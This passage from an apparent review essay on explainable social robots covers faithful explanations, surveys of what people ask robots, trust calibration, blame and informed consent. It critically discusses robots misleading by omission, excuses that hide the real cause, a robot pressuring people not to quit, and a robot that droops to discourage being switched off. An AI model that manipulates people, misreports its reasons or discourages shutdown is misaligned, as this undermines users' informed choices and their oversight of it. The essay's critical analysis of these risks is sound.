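where $\Delta$ runs from −1 to 1 and the result may not leave the range from 0 to 1. If the technical setting is 0.5 and the user strongly objects to jargon, so that $\Delta = -1$, it falls to 0.3. A checker rejects any draft that misstates a number or leaves out a factor whose change would have altered the prediction, and the language model gets up to ten attempts. Olivares-Alarcos and Ahsan (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, take a similar approach with robots. A structured store of facts determines what is true, and a language model words it and adapts it to the user's feedback.

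A robot's explanations can differ in vocabulary and detail and remain faithful, provided that they don't lead people to expect different behaviour. Suppose tests have established that the care robot keeps 1.5 metres from a visitor who looks away and 0.9 metres from one who looks at it. It could tell a child, "I leave more room when people look away," and tell the visitor, "I gave you more room because you looked away, but I can't tell whether you were uncomfortable." It could give an engineer both distances. All three would correctly predict that the robot will come closer to someone who looks at it. A listener who heard only "you seemed uncomfortable" would make the wrong prediction for a relaxed person who avoids eye contact.

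This solution depends on the facts being right. The checker compares the wording with the explanation tool's output, not with the model's workings, and Vineis and colleagues assume that the tool is reliable. For a robot, someone would have to confirm the facts with the kind of test described above and repeat the test after the robot learns something new.

A robot can mislead people by leaving out facts as effectively as by inventing them. If it responds to both a visitor's gaze and her walking stick, it could tell her about the gaze and tell only the engineer about the stick. Everything she heard would be true, but she would not learn about the cause she is most likely to object to. A robot that learned from her reactions which reasons she likes would drift towards omissions like this. Her feedback should therefore change the style of an explanation but never remove an important cause from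 it.

Even a complete and faithful explanation of what caused a robot's behaviour can leave its assumptions about how people should behave unchanged. A robot with a high setting for practical advice might tell an autistic visitor, "Look at me if you would like me to come closer." The advice would work, but she would have to adapt to the robot's model. A better answer would be, "I treat looking away as a sign that someone wants more room. Is that wrong for you?" This states the assumption as well as the cause, and lets her change the robot's behaviour instead of her own.

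## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

The visitor benefits from an answer like this only if she wants to know what the robot assumed about her and can use the information. Researchers on explainable robots have mostly worked on "why" questions. To find out what else people would ask, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected questions from 100 people online.

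### What people would ask a robot

Each person watched short videos of robots doing housework, such as folding shirts or wiping up a spill, and read reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. They wrote down questions they would want to ask the robot and rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each one. Wachowiak and colleagues discarded unclear questions and commands phrased as questions ("Could you clean the fridge?"), which left 1,893 questions. One researcher sorted these into 12 categories. A second person re-sorted 96 of them and agreed with the first in 79% of cases.

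The largest group of questions, 21.4%, was about details of what the robot had done, such as the temperature at which it cooked the food. Another 12.6% were about what else it could do, and 10.7% were about how well the task had gone. "Why" questions made up 9.8%. Only 6.1% were about possible problems ("What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?"), but people rated these the most important, at 4.01 on average. "Why" questions averaged 3.58, and only questions about the robot's beliefs, feelings and opinions scored lower, at 3.53.

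The gap of 0.43 between possible problems and "why" is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but it is smaller than the usual difference between two people's ratings, and no category averaged below 3.5. The ratings still suggest that manufacturers should aim for the IEEE standard's level for answering "what would you do if…?" and not stop at "why did you just do that?".

They are weaker evidence about manners. The robots in the videos mostly did chores while people looked on, and none of them broke a social norm. The same researchers had earlier listed situations in which people demand an explanation, and these often involve something unexpected, such as an error. Each person also saw a given robot do a given task only once. People who have just met a robot naturally ask what it can do, but after living with it for a year they are more likely to ask why it has stopped cleaning during the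 morning news.

People's questions also depend on who they are and what they have seen. Task details were the subject of 36% of questions about written reports but 16% of those about videos. People with little experience of robots asked for such details more often than experienced people did (23.3% against 15.7%), while experienced people asked more about possible problems. Tewari and Lindgren (2022), in *Expecting, understanding, relating, and interacting*, interviewed 20 people aged 23 to 72 about recorded conversations in which a person and a small humanoid robot failed to understand each other. Older and middle-aged people stressed empathy and social norms, whereas younger adults talked about the robot's gaze, response time and sentence length. People of different ages might therefore want explanations for different faults in the same conversation.

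### A robot that explains its own needs

Stange, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Explaining Social Robots*, built a companion robot that answers questions about its behaviour while it is interacting with someone. It has five needs of its own (certainty, energy, social contact, relaxation and entertainment) and keeps track of two of the user's (contact and rest). Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that grows until something satisfies it. The robot has six strategies, which include greeting the user, stretching and driving to its charger. For each possible plan *P*, its software predicts how strong every need will be at the end and adds up the squares:

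$$n_i(P) = n_i + \sum_{S \in P} \left(e_{S,i} + t_S\, g_i\right), \qquad f(P) = \sum_i w_i\, n_i(P)^2$$

Here $n_i$ is the current strength of need $i$, $e_{S,i}$ is the effect of strategy $S$ on that need (negative if the strategy satisfies it), $t_S$ is how long the strategy takes, $g_i$ is how fast the need grows, and $w_i$ is its importance. The robot picks the plan with the smallest $f$ and carries out the first strategy in it.

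Suppose a robot's need for social contact is 0.8 and its need for energy is 0.5, both grow by 0.01 a minute, and both weights are 1. Greeting someone takes a minute and lowers the need for contact by 0.6, so the weighted sum of the squared needs is 0.21² + 0.51², or about 0.30. Charging takes ten minutes and lowers the need for energy by 0.5, so the sum is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. The robot greets the person because that gives the lower sum.

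If the user asks what the robot is doing, it names the action ("I am greeting you"). If the user asks why, it gives the intention behind its current strategy, such as wanting to establish contact. If the user wants to know more, it says which need led to that intention and whether the need was "high", "medium" or merely "existent". The software saves the chosen strategy and the strength of every need at each decision, so these answers are based on data from the decision itself.

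Even so, the explanations can mislead slightly. The robot names the need that the strategy affects most, which may not be the one that mattered most in the choice. If charging lowers the need for energy from 0.3 to 0 and the need for relaxation from 0.9 to 0.7, the square of the energy need falls by 0.09 and the square of the relaxation need by 0.32. Relaxation mattered more, but the robot would say that it needed energy. Some people may also dislike hearing about a robot's needs. Wachowiak and colleagues cite a survey in which 61% thought it wrong for a chatbot to express emotions and 19% thought it acceptable.

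Stange and colleagues tested the robot with 11 people aged 23 to 34, who each spent about seven minutes with it. They had asked participants to find out what the robot was doing and why, so the test does not show how often people would ask unprompted. The software recognised 16 of the 29 requests for an explanation. Nine of these came when the robot had no current action or strategy to report, so it replied, correctly but unhelpfully, that it was doing nothing or had no goal. Only 7 of the 29 requests got an informative answer.

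People often wanted to know why the robot had driven away from them, which was one of the most social things it did. The dialogue software had triggered that movement directly, so it did not appear in the log the robot used to build its explanations. Engineers who log only a robot's deliberate decisions may therefore miss the behaviour that people most want explained.

People rated the explanations 5.27 on a seven-point scale for being understandable, significantly above the midpoint of 4. They rated them 4.0 for helping them see why the robot acted as it did, and 4.09 for justifying its behaviour. Nobody met a version of the robot without explanations, so these ratings cannot show whether the explanations improved anything.

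### Different ways in which an explanation can help

An explanation can be easy to understand and still leave people no wiser about the robot. Take the toy robot after Lesson A and then Lesson B, when it waits if music is playing and otherwise vacuums, even beside guests. Suppose it tells its hosts, at a party with music, "I waited because you have guests." The explanation is false, but it would do well on some measures:

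| Outcome | What a researcher would ask | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Are the hosts satisfied with the explanation? | Yes |
| Felt understanding | Do they say they understand the robot? | Yes |
| Prediction | Can they say what it will do when the music stops? | No, they expect it to go on waiting |
| Correction | Does the explanation help them fix the fault? | No, they see no fault |
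| Warranted trust | Do they rely on the robot more when it is right than when it is wrong? | No, they rely on it either way |

Questionnaires mostly measure the first two outcomes, along with trust of any kind. Whether the trust is warranted takes more work to find out. A simple measure is

$$\text{calibration} = \text{reliance when the robot is right} - \text{reliance when it is wrong}$$

If people follow a robot's advice 90% of the time when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, calibration, measured as the difference, is 30 percentage points. If an explanation raises both figures to 95%, people trust the robot more, but they can no longer tell its good advice from its bad.

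### Predicting what the robot will do

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* directly measured how well people could predict a robot's behaviour. In it, 39 people learned the policies of two simulated robots on small grids. One was a taxi that had to deliver a package while avoiding mud, and the other could save energy by picking up a skateboard. Plain coloured shapes replaced things like mud so that people could not rely on common sense.

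Everyone watched the same demonstrations and took practice tests along the way. One group simply predicted the robot's path. A second group also explained its predictions in writing. The third saw a wrong path based on a common mistake, said what was wrong with it and then gave the right one, as pupils sometimes do in mathematics lessons. Everyone then predicted paths on new grids, and 30 people did so again one to one and a half days later. Besides counting perfect answers, the study measured how costly the mistakes were:

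$$\text{regret} = \text{reward for the robot's real path} - \text{reward for the predicted path}$$

The groups did not differ significantly in perfect answers or regret on either test. They also did not differ in how much they felt the lessons improved their understanding or in how taxing they found them. The study supported none of its six hypotheses. Its abstract nevertheless suggests that erroneous examples and self-explanation improve retention, because those two groups gave slightly more perfect answers on the later test and the first group gave slightly fewer. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.590 for perfect answers and p = 0.234 for regret).

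The experiment was also too small to show that the methods don't work. Researchers often express an effect as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. With *n* people in each of two groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about

$$d = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For groups of 13, *d* is about 1.1, which would be a very large effect for a teaching method. The study's own estimate is that each group would need 20 to 40 people. Because everyone saw demonstrations, the study also could not test whether demonstrations help people more than no explanation.

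In a pilot, people tended to rate a practice test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. If that is common, asking people whether an explanation improved their understanding will favour explanations that leave their beliefs unchanged. This could be a bigger problem for explanations of manners than for explanations about yellow squares, because people already have firm ideas about why somebody would keep quiet around guests.

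### Correcting the robot

Explanations may be more useful when a robot uses them to ask for help. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from a weakness in learning by demonstration. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry a mug may always keep the mug upright but pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the mug to think of it. In their model, the probability that a person demonstrates the path $\tau$ is

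$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

where $\phi_i$ measures a feature of the path, such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it. If $\beta_i$ is close to zero, the demonstration reveals nothing about $\theta_i$. The software therefore looks for relevant features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations. The robot names the feature in a sentence ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for more demonstrations.

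Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm, which they guided by hand. The neglected feature was distance from the laptop in one task and distance from people in the other. Each person worked under three conditions: the robot asked for demonstrations without comment, first showed what it had learned so far, or named the neglected feature. It always named the right feature, so the experiment tested whether the message was useful, not whether the robot could find its own gaps.

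Merker and colleagues then measured the quality of the paths the robot would now choose, on a scale where the difference between the worst and best paths is 1. Naming the feature produced a small but consistent improvement of 0.021, while the other conditions made the result worse by 0.018 and 0.016 (p < 0.001).

Much of the benefit came from how the software interpreted the new demonstrations. After naming a feature, the robot could assume that people were attending to it, so the software gave it a high $\beta$. When the researchers applied the same weighting under all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, even the demonstrations that followed an explanation made the result worse by 0.017. The explanation seems to have helped mainly by establishing what the demonstration was about. This is a real benefit, because a robot that has not asked about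 a feature has no good reason to assume that people are thinking of it.

The explanation directed people's attention. Nearly all of them said they had concentrated on the named feature, whereas those who watched the robot's own attempt often misidentified what it had got wrong. But naming the feature did not significantly reduce their workload. Five people liked the explanation best, five preferred to watch the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance.

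One such question could have made the order of the toy robot's lessons irrelevant. In Lesson A, the robot lowered its weights on people and music equally. If it had asked which of them was the problem and the owner had said the music, only the weight on music would have fallen, giving weights of (0, −0.5). Lesson B would then have changed nothing, whether it came before or after Lesson A. But the robot would still not clean an empty room with the radio on, because nobody had told it that music matters only when someone is listening.

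### Satisfaction and trust

Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, had a four-legged robot lead people along a hallway while a language model described its movements aloud. Of the twelve participants, two were blind or visually impaired and ten wore eye masks. Each person made six trips, two with each of three versions of the commentary. In the first version, the model received information only about obstacles. In the second, it also received the robot's planned path. In the third, it received the path and a longer record of recent obstacles, and it spoke every two seconds instead of every three.

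People were most satisfied with the second version, which averaged 3.74 out of 5, against 3.30 for the first and 3.26 for the third. Only the difference between the second and third was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*d* = 0.86). Trust followed the same pattern, at 3.81 for the second version and 3.49 for the third (*d* = 0.78), but the difference was not significant after correction. The third version differed from the second in two ways, so it is unclear from the ratings whether people disliked the extra talk or the content that came with it. Sighted people complained of being overloaded, but the two blind or visually impaired people did not.

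Every version gave explanations, so the experiment compared kinds of commentary and cannot show whether commentary raises trust. Young and colleagues emphasise the strong correlation between satisfaction with the explanations and trust in the robot (*r* = 0.949), which means that one score accounts for 90% of the variation in the other. Good explanations may create trust, or people who liked the robot may have given it high marks on both questionnaires.

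Some of the trust was unwarranted. The second and third versions sometimes announced a turn that did not exist, and because the robot did not detect walls or support beams, some people had minor collisions with them. Yet both blind or visually impaired participants said that the robot's definite tone made them trust it. "It wasn't guessing," one of them said. The researchers had limited the language model to eight words at a time, which left little room to express doubt. The reassuring tone was probably partly a result of that limit, and it did not indicate whether the robot was right. One sighted participant became less satisfied after noticing a mismatch between the commentary and the robot's movement, as one would hope, but a person who cannot see the hallway has fewer chances to notice such a mismatch.

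Wachowiak and colleagues cite an earlier finding that explanations did more to repair trust after a robot's mistake among people with a positive attitude to robots than among sceptics, who might examine an explanation most closely. The finding does not show whether the robot deserved to be trusted again.

### Blame

When the robot vacuums during a conversation, its hosts may care less about the cause than about whether it had a good reason. Malle and the psychologist Elizabeth Phillips state their conclusion in the title of a 2023 paper, *A Robot's Justifications, but Not Explanations, Mitigate People's Moral Criticism and Preserve Their Trust*. This makes sense, because the justification "You asked for a clean floor by seven" appeals to something the hosts wanted, whereas they learn only that the robot is unreliable from the explanation "my camera missed two of you".

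For a learned policy, this difference gives manufacturers a bad incentive, because mentioning the request will calm people even if the camera error was the real cause.

Less blame is not always better. A robot that learns from corrections needs people to object when it behaves badly, and they may not bother once they have accepted an excuse. Stange and colleagues report that in their earlier video studies, observers rated a robot's unwanted behaviour as more desirable after the robot explained it. If people in a real home reacted the same way, the explanation would make the fault easier to live with and less likely to disappear.

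### Whether information secures consent

Owners can also use explanations to decide whether they want to live with a robot. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, doubt that information is enough for that decision. Informed consent, which the law developed for medicine and research, requires people to understand what they are agreeing to and to be free to refuse. A patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" without realising that the surgeon will remove an entire organ has received information but has not given informed consent.

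Social robots make both requirements harder to meet. A robot's smile, steady gaze or hesitant movement works because people respond to it as they would to a living being's, and they may keep responding that way after they are told it is only a mechanism. Berzuk and colleagues describe an experiment in which people did tedious tasks for a robot and knew they could quit at any time. When they tried to quit, the robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Some obeyed because they believed the robot could not respond to anything new, so they felt pressured by its apparent stupidity as well as by its social manner.

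The experiment is good evidence that people who are allowed to leave may not feel able to. It is weaker evidence that explanations are useless, because participants knew they could stop but apparently didn't know that the robot would follow a script to keep them there. A fairer test of explanations would warn half the participants about the script beforehand. People also respond strongly to films they know are fictional, and few people would say that this invalidates their decision to watch them.

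The argument is most convincing when a cue affects someone's decision to use the robot. Suppose a companion robot droops whenever its owner reaches for the off switch. The manufacturer could explain that the droop is there to keep the robot in use, and the owner might understand this perfectly and still feel too guilty to switch it off. Removing the droop would protect the owner better than explaining it. Berzuk and colleagues similarly recommend that designers reduce the mismatch between what a robot appears to be and what it is, and avoid influencing people's decision about whether to interact with it. They accept that some mismatch is unavoidable in any social robot.

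They also compare makers of social robots to bars. The law gives bars a duty of care towards drinkers, because bars profit from selling the drinks that weaken drinkers' judgement. A company that profits when people become attached to its robot might owe them a similar duty, however much it has disclosed.

A spoken explanation can be one of the cues that influence people. Stange and colleagues' robot makes a hand gesture with every explanation, which presumably makes the robot seem more sincere without making the explanation any truer. Owners deciding whether to keep a robot would do better to read the same information away from it.

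An ordinary consent form cannot describe the habits the robot will learn from a family, because those habits do not yet exist when the family agrees to have it. The family could agree to limits on how far the robot may change, and the manufacturer could ask for consent again when the robot reaches them. The robot may also learn from the reactions of guests, who have not agreed to anything.

### Explanations of a robot that changes over weeks

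None of these experiments followed a robot whose behaviour changed while people lived with it. People spent seven minutes with the self-explaining robot, the guide-dog trials consisted of six short trips, and participants who studied robot policies returned after a day or so to an unchanged policy. Wachowiak and colleagues say they would like to study how people's questions change over repeated interactions with the same robot, and this would be a good first step.

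A better experiment would put learning robots into homes for two or three months. One group of households would get no explanations, a second would get an accurate explanation on the first day, and a third would get a new explanation whenever the robot's behaviour changed. Every week, the researchers would ask people to predict what the robot would do in ten situations, including some in which its behaviour had recently changed. They would also record whether people's corrections had the intended effect and whether people relied on the robot when they shouldn't. To have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (*d* = 0.5) between two groups, they would need about 63 households in each group, or nearly 190 robots in total. The cost may be one reason nobody has done this experiment.

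The second group might do worst. If its members had the toy robot, their explanation would be out of date after one night of replayed training, and they would wrongly expect the robot to vacuum beside guests whenever the music was off. People who had never heard an explanation and assumed the robot was being polite would correctly expect it to wait.
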